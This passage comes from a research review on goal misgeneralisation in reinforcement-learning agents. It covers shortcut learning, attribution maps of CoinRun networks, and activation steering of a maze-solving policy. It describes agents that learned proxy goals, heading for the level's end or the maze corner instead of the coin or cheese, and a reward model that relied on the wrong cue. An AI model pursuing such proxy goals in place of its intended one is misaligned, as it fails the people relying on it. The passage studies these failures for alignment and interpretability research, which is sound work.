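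Pooling makes position harder to use but does not remove it. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs in one cell of a black grid and trained a network to name the cell. It was 100 per cent accurate, even though it ended with global average pooling, because the convolutional layers had learned to use different channels for different places. When the researchers randomly shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy on a 7 × 7 grid was only 21.4 per cent, while a network trained to recognise the object in the photograph lost much less accuracy. The location networks were trained specifically to report position, so the experiment shows that position can survive pooling but doesn't establish whether an agent would learn to encode it.

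### Pooling and coordinates in agents

On Procgen, Trumpp and colleagues' largest pooled network scored 17 per cent higher on unseen levels than Impala-CNN, with 35 per cent fewer parameters. The researchers also measured how much the agents' choices depend on absolute position in Bigfish, a game in which the player's fish eats smaller fish. They shifted all the fish together by up to 8 pixels over an unchanged background, so the fish's relative positions stayed the same. The flattened network's action probabilities changed substantially, while the pooled network's changed much less.

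Flattening did better than pooling only in CoinRun and Ninja, mainly early in training. In both games the picture stays centred on the character, so an obstacle two cells ahead always appears at the same place in the image, which makes position-specific weights useful. With longer training on the hard setting, the pooled network finished ahead in these games too.

Pooling may help for some reason other than insensitivity to shifts. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) attribute similar gains in Atari games to the smaller connection between the convolutional and dense layers. Enlarging that connection alone hurt performance about as much as enlarging the whole network. Removing most of the connection's weights helped, even though the remaining weights were still tied to particular positions. In Procgen, however, Trumpp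 and colleagues found no gain from removing weights across the network.

Neither study moved the goal away from its usual place. Pooling might help in the maze, where a corner-seeking agent has to locate the corner. It seems less likely to help in CoinRun, where an agent can run right without knowing its position.

Liu and colleagues instead gave networks more information about position. Their CoordConv layer receives two extra channels containing each pixel's row and column number, scaled from −1 to 1. If position is irrelevant, training can set the weights on these channels to zero. With A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, adding the layer improved scores in six of nine Atari games, made little difference in two and slightly lowered the score in one. With another algorithm, Ape-X, the researchers noticed no immediate difference. So explicit coordinates can help an agent, but scores in games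 with fixed layouts don't show whether the agent uses them as a shortcut.

### Cues that are easy to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Their experiments use classifiers. In the simplest one, each example belongs to one of two classes and has two features, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. The sign of z_c gives the right class 90 per cent of the time, and the sign of z_s might do so 85 per cent of the time. The network receives 100 numbers,

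x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s,

where w_c and w_s are random directions and each α sets how strongly a feature appears in the input. Increasing α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive. An ideal classifier would undo the scaling and rely mainly on z_c. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied too heavily on z_s when α_s was 64 times α_c, and deeper networks did so more. Linear networks were nearly unbiased.

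An approximate theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer explains the trade-off. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c, where α is a feature's strength and μ is the average size of the feature in its class. Since μ is about 1.28 for the core feature and 1.04 for the shortcut, the preference reverses when the shortcut is about 1.24 times as strong as the core feature. The theory predicts only the direction of the preference, not the size of the effect.

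In images, the size of an object has a similar effect. When a circle's colour and a square's colour both predicted the class, a standard image classifier favoured the larger shape, even if its colour was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds placed on misleading backgrounds, classifiers recognised the birds better when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the right label, so the two can be hard to separate in practice.

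Colour should be easy for a network to use because the input already contains it as three numbers per pixel. One filter in the first layer can pick out yellow, and some maze agents seem to have found their goal through a single colour channel. Recognising a shape requires comparing neighbouring pixels, which is harder when the object is only a few pixels wide. But colour isn't always the easier cue, since Brown and Young's agents followed crosses rather than red objects.

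In the closest test in agents, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, extra copies of the dish's grid made agents more likely to seek the dish. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the copies increased the dish's availability without changing its predictivity.

### How one cue slows the learning of another

Availability affects which cue a network learns first. Once the network gets its examples right using that cue, its errors are too small for it to learn much about another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this gradient starvation.

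A simple classifier shows the effect. Suppose colour and shape both predict the class perfectly, but colour appears in the input with strength 3 and shape with strength 1. The classifier's score for the right class is

m = 3w₁ + w₂,

and its probability of being right is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Both weights start at zero. Each small training step changes a weight in proportion to its feature's strength times 1 − p, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. Colour's contribution to the score, 3w₁, is therefore nine times shape's.

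When m reaches 5, colour contributes 4.5 and shape 0.5, and the classifier is 99.3 per cent certain. The training steps are now about a seventy-fifth of their original size. Without colour, the same amount of training would have raised shape's contribution to about 2.6. When tested on an input with the colour of one class and the shape of the other, the classifier strongly favours the class that matches the colour.

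*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this effect for very wide classifiers and proposes a remedy, spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)ŷ² to the training loss. Here ŷ is the network's output and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty stops a single cue from making the network extremely confident, so learning the other cues can still reduce the loss.

The paper tests the remedy on coloured handwritten digits, which the network has to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can predict at most 75 per cent of them, while colour predicts 80 to 90 per cent in training and 10 per cent in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling. With spectral decoupling, the network still learned colour, but shape could outweigh it. However, the researchers tuned the method using the test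 condition, which a designer who didn't know the shortcut could not do. Colour was also more reliable than shape in training, so starvation isn't needed to explain why an ordinary network preferred it.

Something similar could happen in an agent trained by reward. Once running right reliably leads to the coin, the critic predicts the reward and the advantages shrink towards zero. The network then gets little training signal for learning what a coin looks like. The blocking that Brown and Young saw in their maze agents fits this account, but the proof applies to classifiers, not agents, and an agent's training data also change as it learns.

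### Simpler goals and more frequent rewards

Langosco and colleagues conjectured that a proxy goal may be easier to learn than the true goal for two reasons. The proxy goal may depend on simpler features, or on features the network's inductive biases favour. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. Their experiments did not test these reasons separately.

The dish experiment tested prominence rather than simplicity, because the dish's grid had more copies but was no simpler than the cheese's.

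Langosco and colleagues suggested that density might explain why their agent collected too many keys. When keys are scarce, every new key soon leads to a reward. A critic can therefore learn to raise its estimate when the agent picks up a key, which encourages key collecting before any chest opens. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game, they tracked the average number of keys in the agent's inventory and treated an average above three as a sign that the agent overvalued them. This average rose where the true return was low, which supports the claim that the agent collected too many keys. The experiment doesn't explain why, because it varied how common the distinguishing levels were, not how often the agent could achieve each goal.

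*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) offers indirect evidence from language-model agents trained by reward, which learned to choose tools from superficial cues in the prompt. The shortcut weakened as the cue's correlation with the task fell, and largely disappeared below about 80 per cent. Adding a dense reward based on whether a tool was necessary eliminated it. This fits the idea that a dense true goal can compete better with a proxy, but the added reward also told the agents when a tool was needed, so density may not have been the cause.

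### Shifting the image

Random cropping is a common way to make a network less dependent on absolute position. In *CURL* (2020), the agent sees a random 84 × 84 crop of a 100 × 100 image, so a stationary object can shift by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically between crops. These shifts also train the dense layer's weights for neighbouring positions.

Training image classifiers on shifted images makes them less dependent on position but does not eliminate the dependence. In a 2021 study of pooling, Islam and colleagues trained a network on two crops of each picture and penalised differences between its internal representations of them. When images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, were randomly shifted by up to 8 pixels, the network gave the same answer 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for ordinary training. Its accuracy stayed at 72.6 per cent.

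Cropping often helps agents too. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared eight ways of altering the images and found cropping the most effective in half of the Procgen games. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) reports that in simulated walking and running tasks, cropping made the agent's attention maps concentrate on the robot's body instead of irrelevant scenery. The Procgen test levels came from the ordinary generator, though, so they don't show whether cropping makes an agent follow a goal that has moved.

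Random cropping may not remove this shortcut, because it moves the whole picture and leaves the cheese in the same corner of the maze. An agent can no longer rely on a fixed set of pixels, but it can still find the corner from the surrounding walls, and going there earns full reward. Moving the cheese within the maze would break the link between the cheese and the corner.

Random colour changes have a clearer effect on a colour shortcut, because they can alter the goal's colour without altering its shape. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them as the best choice for some Procgen games, and suggests that they help in Climber because its backgrounds vary so much between levels. But the designer has to know that colour is irrelevant to the task. If the agent had to fetch the red object and leave the blue one, changing the colours would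 remove the information it needs.

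## Attribution maps of the CoinRun networks

Attribution maps are the usual first tool for finding which parts of the image a CoinRun agent's network responds to, since watching the agent run past a moved coin shows only its behavior. Two groups of researchers made these maps for CoinRun networks. The first found a network that seemed to assign value to the coin, while the second found that the end wall mattered at least as much.

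### How to make an attribution map

The simplest maps use gradients. If V is the critic's estimate of future reward and xᵢ is the value of one pixel, the gradient ∂V/∂xᵢ is the rate at which V changes as the pixel changes. The map highlights pixels with large gradients. The same method works for the actor's score for an action. But a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, and the changes that affect the network most may not look like anything that happens in the game.

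Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead blurred one small region of the image at a time. The altered image is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where I is the original image, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a soft-edged spot that fades to 0 away from its centre. The importance of the spot is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π is the list of scores that the actor gives to the possible actions. Repeating this across the image produces the map. Covering a region with a grey square is simpler, but the square adds a colour and edges of its own, and the network may react to those. Blurring a ball mainly makes its exact position uncertain.

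Both methods measure how much an output depends on a region of one image. They don't show which property of the region matters or how the network would respond if the same object were somewhere else.

### A test with planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps could reveal a shortcut they had planted. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The pixels encoded an expert agent's most likely action for one group of agents and had random values for a control group. Both groups learned to imitate the expert by predicting its actions, rather than learning from reward.

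After training, all the agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them. The attribution maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games. The maps also helped 31 students judge which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 48 per cent chose the agent with the useful hints and 36 per cent chose the control agent. With the maps added, 26 per cent chose the agent with the hints and 58 per cent chose the control agent.

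The test shows that an attribution map can reveal a shortcut that isn't apparent from an agent's behaviour. It was an easy case, though, because the hint pixels were separate from the rest of the game and the researchers knew where to look. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is right next to the end wall and both predict the reward, so a blurred spot centred on one can easily affect the other.

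### Features inside a CoinRun network

In 2020, researchers published a study of a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels for about 2 billion steps. The agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers mapped the importance of activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, rather than the importance of pixels.

They used a method called integrated gradients. Let a be the layer's activations and F the rest of the network, from this layer to the critic's output. The attribution is

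a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα,

with a separate value for each channel and place. The values add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the critic's actual estimate and its estimate with the whole layer set to zero. Suppose the estimate rises with a coin channel's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays level. At an activation of 3 the ordinary gradient is zero, so the coin seems irrelevant. Integrated gradients add up the slope all the way from 0 to 3 and credit the coin with the full rise.

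The team then collected attributions from a few thousand images and used non-negative matrix factorisation to look for a small number of channel combinations that could reproduce most of these attributions. Each combination, or feature, consisted mostly of a single channel. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most, with labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". Coins usually raised the critic's estimate and enemies usually lowered it.

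The labels were approximate. For example, the coin feature also responded to a white square at the top left of the screen, which in this version of the game shows that the character is running right at full speed. Once, the critic's estimate of the chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown background shape, which happened to be next to a wall, as a coin.

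### Removing features from the network

To check two of the labels, the team edited the network's weights to stop a given feature from reaching later layers. They then recorded how often the agent failed and what it had hit. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels lost to each hazard.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
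| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly caused the failures expected from the feature's label, which is much better evidence for the label than a highlighted region. But the agent without the buzzsaw feature still did far better than the original agent when buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

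Both edits concerned hazards, so they didn't test the coin feature. Removing that feature might not have changed much in ordinary levels, because an agent that runs to the right will reach the coin even if it can't detect it.

The researchers recognised that correlations in the levels could distort the attributions. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. All three versions would give the same estimates in every training level, but different ones once the coin moved.

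### Do varied levels make features readable?

The team found clear features only in networks trained on many levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which states that a network usually learns understandable features of a given kind, whether small visual patterns or whole objects, if and only if its training levels vary enough in that respect. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the understandable features were object detectors. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to memorise particular arrangements of colours.

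To test the idea, the researchers trained networks on different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two of the researchers then independently judged how many of each network's features made sense. The table averages their results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
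| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

When trained on 100 levels, the critic seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level takes. But the judgements were subjective. In one network, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

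Even if the hypothesis is correct, an interpretable feature doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the intended goal. The 100,000 levels varied enough to produce a recognisable coin detector, but the coin was at the end of every level.

### The same tools with moved coins

The group that first moved the coin also tested the 2020 team's published network. Like the group's own agents, it ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only by accident. The network therefore ignored coins in new places, even though it had a coin feature that raised the critic's estimate.

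The group then applied the 2020 team's tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's estimate. One feature had clearly detected coins in ordinary levels, but now several features responded to images with coins, some of which mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect a coin independently of its surroundings. The group considered these results somewhat inconclusive.

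Langosco and colleagues (2022) instead used plain gradient maps of the critic. They averaged each pixel's gradient over the three colours, smoothed the map, and ignored whether the influence was positive or negative because the signs were hard to interpret. For instance, buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the critic's estimate. In both ordinary and moved-coin levels, the maps strongly highlighted the end wall, and occasionally the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. They concluded only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, which might still have some influence.

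### Objections to the moved-coin analysis

The 2020 study's lead researcher agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the feature analysis.

The analysis mixed two versions of CoinRun. The network had trained on the original game, which shows the character's speed in small grey squares at the top left. The moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks these squares. The images therefore differed from the training images in two ways, and some of the changes in the features may have come from the missing squares rather than the moved coin. The missing squares could especially affect the coin feature, which also responded to one of them.

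The group had also used the moved-coin levels both to select the most important features and to measure their effect on the critic. A coin feature whose effect had weakened might not have been selected, and its absence would then look like a complete loss of influence. The proposed remedy was to select features in ordinary levels and measure the same features in the moved-coin levels.

If the coin feature had less effect, the early layers might be responding less to a coin in an unusual place, which would mean that the network partly fails to recognise a moved coin. Alternatively, the later layers might be giving that response less weight, which would mean that the network recognises the coin but attaches little value to it. The researcher expected a mixture of both.

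The last problem was that the example images were only those that produced the strongest responses, so a feature that depends slightly on coins can have coins in most of its examples. Similarly, in the 2020 study, one feature's examples all contained buzzsaws, although it often responded to platforms without any. Coins in the examples for several features therefore don't show that the network had spread its coin detection across those features.

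These objections weaken the claim that the coin detector fails when the coin moves. They don't affect the behavioural result, and most don't apply to the 2022 gradient maps, which were made without selecting features and come from agents trained on the Procgen version.

### Why a highlighted object need not be the goal

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use attribution maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

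They then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming the ball through it. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably follow the gap, so the highlighting depended at least partly on location. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps seemed to highlight enemies near the player more, but measurements showed no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance and its importance.

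The third test concerned Amidar's score display, which the maps highlighted throughout the game. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All these changes affected the agent's reward, often because it died early, so the maps had correctly identified something the agent used. But they didn't show how the agent used it, because the display remained about as prominent whichever change was made, even though some changes did much more harm than others.

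Reward models, like the network trained on GPT-4's preferences in the maze study, show the same gap. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained one on a grid where an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal square. The network received the images before and after each move. Gradient maps showed that it used almost only the second image, in which a successful agent covers the goal. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible, and confirmed this with edited images. The network predicted a reward near 1 when the goal was removed, and nearly 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them. The goal square was important to the network's output, but a visible goal lowered the predicted reward.

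Relying on the wrong feature doesn't always lead to bad behaviour either. When Michaud and colleagues trained an agent on this network's rewards in a grid with two goals, it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, their reward network relied mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the network's predictions much noisier, but an agent trained on those noisier predictions still scored 540, compared with 712 when the display was visible.

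A highlighted coin in CoinRun is similarly ambiguous, because the network might value the coin itself or use it as a sign that the end of the level is near. The CoinRun maps discussed here describe the critic, which doesn't choose the actions. When the end wall was permeable, the actor steered the agent straight past the place the critic valued most.

### Later studies

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict CoinRun rewards from about 900,000 recorded moves, then edited the images by hand. The table gives the average predicted reward for 16 moves in which the character reaches the coin, so the correct answer is always 10. The table also includes images of random noise, with the same image used before and after the move.

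| Images | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin shifted left | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed above the character | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Random noise | 9.9 | 70.5 |

The networks had learned to recognise the usual arrangement of character and coin rather than contact between them in general. They weren't simply detecting the end wall, since replacing it with more platform past the coin didn't appear to cause errors. This is consistent with the results for Langosco and colleagues' critic, which had a different task. A reward network has to recognise the moment of success, while a critic has to estimate the chance of success from further away, and the wall is useful for that estimate.

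Filan also trained linear probes, which are linear models that predict a quantity from a network's activations. Even when the coin was in view, the best probe for the distance between character and coin had a mean squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for always guessing the average. The networks therefore contained some information about distance, but no precise linear measure of it.

In an experiment described in *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, researchers replaced a CoinRun agent's internal response to buzzsaws with its response to boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, though the draft gives no figures. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares attribution maps for five kinds of CoinRun agent, but each trained for only 1 million steps, compared with 200 million for Langosco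 and colleagues' agents.

Newer studies often look for features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe activations using a few features at a time from a larger set. But in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, single channels already contained every interpretable feature the autoencoders found, usually in an equally clear or clearer form. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks its features against labelled concepts and the agent's moves in a shape-sorting game, but the game has only two closely related rules and the evidence from the moves is qualitative.

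## Goal-tracking channels in the maze network

The CoinRun studies mainly measured which parts of an image affected a network's output. Researchers studying the maze agent went further and changed activations inside the network as the mouse chose its moves. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels that track the cheese and used them to steer the mouse. They could also steer it towards the corner, but didn't find where in the network its preference for the corner comes from.

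The maze network is one of Langosco and colleagues' trained agents, with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In its training mazes, the cheese was at a random open square in the top-right 5 × 5 region. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes goes to the top-right corner, and in some mazes reaches neither.

### The choice at the decision square

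Each maze has only one route between any two squares, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and then split. Mini and colleagues call the square where they split the decision square. Some mazes have none because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, and in those mazes it is impossible to tell from the mouse's path whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner.

The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so a forecaster who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes held back from the fitting. It used three distances:

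- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. The cheese's distance from the corner was the most informative. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues first described the project in a March 2023 post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In one maze from that post, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it wouldn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

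Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues at least two goals, and that the maze determines which one it follows. This fits the agent's training, which rewarded it only for reaching cheese near the corner. The regression can't establish that the goals are separate, though. A single rule such as "head for the corner, but turn aside for cheese that is close to it" might predict the agent's behavior just as well.

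An agent that only minimized steps would ignore the third distance, which is measured in a straight line. If straight-line distance also matters, the mouse is responding partly to how close the cheese looks. But this is the weakest of the three effects. Its coefficient is −0.516 in the regression on three distances and +0.523 in a regression on six, although the paper describes its sign as stable. The researchers also fitted the three-distance regression to 13 of the networks, trained with cheese regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. The other two coefficients were negative in all 13, but this one was zero in three networks and positive in another. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps.

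### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Grietzer looked through them with a tool that redrew each channel as the cheese moved around the maze. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. According to the March 2023 post, setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less inclined to go to the cheese and had no other visible effect. The team eventually identified eleven cheese-tracking channels by eye.

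A channel that tracks the cheese may not influence the mouse, or may also carry other information, such as where the walls are. Mini and colleagues tested for both possibilities by resampling. While the network processed one maze, they replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should not affect the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If they also influence the mouse, it should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze when the two locations differ.

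In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases where the cheese locations differed and 11 per cent where they matched. The channels therefore influence the mouse mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else.

A second measurement included a control. The table gives the average change in the action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes.

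| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed. The changes are small partly because they are averaged over whole mazes, including many squares where the mouse has no real choice. The 0.88 per cent is harder to explain. It would be close to zero if the eleven channels carried only the cheese's location, but it is higher than the figure for random channels. The researchers suspect they happened to pick channels that strongly influence actions in general.

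### Steering with a single activation

If later layers use positive values in channel 55 to locate the cheese, setting a positive value elsewhere in the channel should draw the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze. The researchers chose a target square, found the matching cell in the channel's 16 × 16 grid and set its activation to 5.5 at every step. The rest of the network ran as usual. The mouse often went to the target instead of the real cheese.

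The edit worked best for targets near the mouse's usual route to the top right, and it often failed elsewhere. The researchers had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on one maze. The same edit had a very similar effect in channel 88, but in channel 42 it seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze.

To score the edits, Mini and colleagues calculated how probable the direct route to each target was. For a route of t steps, the score is

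P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t),

where p₁ is the probability that the mouse takes the correct action at the first step, and so on. This is a geometric mean, so a long route doesn't score lower merely for being long. The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes and averaged the score over all possible targets. In 13 × 13 mazes, the edit to channel 55 scored 0.647. A smaller edit of 1.0 to each of the eleven channels scored 0.695.

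These scores are not arrival rates. A mouse that took the correct action with probability 0.647 at each of 20 steps would follow the direct route without error only about once in 6,000 attempts, though it could still arrive after some wrong moves. Real cheese attracted the mouse to a square more strongly than either edit did, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese.

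### The cheese vector

Another way of steering doesn't require finding the right channels. The researchers put the mouse at the start of a maze and recorded all 32,768 activations, A, once with the cheese present and once without it. The cheese vector is the difference:

v_cheese = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese).

The vector v_cheese is the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without cheese. In a network with only two activations, for example, these might be (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the vector would be (1, 1). At every later step in the same maze, the researchers replaced the activations A with A + αv_cheese, where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it.

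At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the result there is trivial. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different but the vector is the same, so the subtraction is not guaranteed to work. In 100 mazes, however, it still substantially reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the vector's effect was not just general damage.

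Adding the cheese vector had no effect. Grietzer suggested that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at one place, so subtracting it would hide the cheese, but adding it would change nothing if the network already detects the cheese. In support of this, a vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, and subtracting the vector often has the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese. The two effects differ in a few mazes, so the explanation is incomplete.

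### The top-right vector

Grietzer had also noticed that the mouse was more strongly attracted to the top right when the maze had a path to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, used this to make a second vector. Turner opened such a path in a maze and calculated

v_corner = A(maze with the added path) − A(original maze),

again with the mouse at the start. (The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper has the two mazes the other way round, but its appendix agrees with Turner.)

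Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner, including in mazes where it normally stopped short. Larger multiples sometimes strengthened the effect, but in one maze a multiple of 20 pushed the mouse down and left. A vector from one maze often worked in others, though one from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector together produced both effects.

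Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and Turner could not explain why. This asymmetry and the cheese vector's would both make sense if each vector represents something that is either present or absent. The cheese is already in the maze, so subtracting its vector could remove it from the network's representation, but adding the vector would change nothing. Subtracting the top-right vector would usually have no effect because most mazes have no path to the extreme corner, though adding the vector could make the network represent one. This is conjecture, but one could test it by subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that already has such a path.

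Turner repeated the cheese-vector experiment with Langosco and colleagues' other maze networks. It worked in essentially all those that made detours for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the network trained with a 2 × 2 cheese region. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square never made such detours, so there was nothing to suppress. The evidence for the eleven channels and the top-right vector, however, comes only from the 5 × 5 network.

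### Steering the corner preference without locating it

A reader of the March 2023 post asked why it described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when the channel might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that normally contains the cheese. On this view, changing where the agent locates the cheese is one way to change its motivation.

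The results fit the reader's description at least as well. Subtracting the cheese vector mostly acts like hiding the cheese, and editing channel 55 acts like moving it. Neither intervention changes the weight the network gives to cheese relative to the corner, which determines whether the mouse goes to the wrong place.

The eleven channels track the cheese, which is the intended goal. They continue to do so when the cheese lies outside the training region, so the mouse's trips to the corner don't seem to come from a failure to detect it. Trinh and colleagues, by contrast, thought their CoinRun agent had no internal representation of the moved coin. During training, the cheese's position had varied within a 5 × 5 region, while the coin had always been in the same place.

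For the corner preference, Mini and colleagues found only a vector spread over all 128 channels. Adding the vector strengthens the preference, but subtracting it doesn't remove the preference. The vector also doesn't reveal which activations produce the preference in an unedited network.

### Channels that point the wrong way

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a post from July 2023, got closer to the source of the mistake by examining the last convolutional layer. It compared the network's activations in pairs of mazes where a one-wall difference changed the direction of the route to the cheese. Channel 121's activations had a high sum when the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese, and channel 73's had a high sum when it had to go right.

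These signals were reliable only when the cheese was in the training region. The percentages in the table are out of the cases where the mouse was at a decision square and channel 73's sum was above 30.

| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the cheese goes right | 98 | 33 |
| Route to the corner goes right | 2 | 67 |
| Mouse goes right | 98 | 98 |

The mouse followed the signal equally often whether the cheese was in the training region or elsewhere, but when the cheese was elsewhere, the signal usually pointed to the corner. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because decision squares tend to be nearer the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region.

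Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. This shows that the channel affects behaviour, but not that it specifically represents the corner, because any change that makes the mouse go up less often should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

The author hypothesizes that many components each push for an action, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. No single channel is decisive, and the mouse in the example still went to the cheese when the author zeroed 16 important channels at once. The hypothesis doesn't explain why channels that point to the cheese in training point to the corner elsewhere. The author's "wild guess" is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, and that later training for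 the cheese never fully removed the habit. Brown and Young's agents, which kept preferences from an earlier goal, make this more plausible, but nobody has traced these channels through training.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) also found that the cheese's proximity had its strongest influence in the later layers, especially in the dense layer just before the critic's output.

### Tests in hand-made mazes

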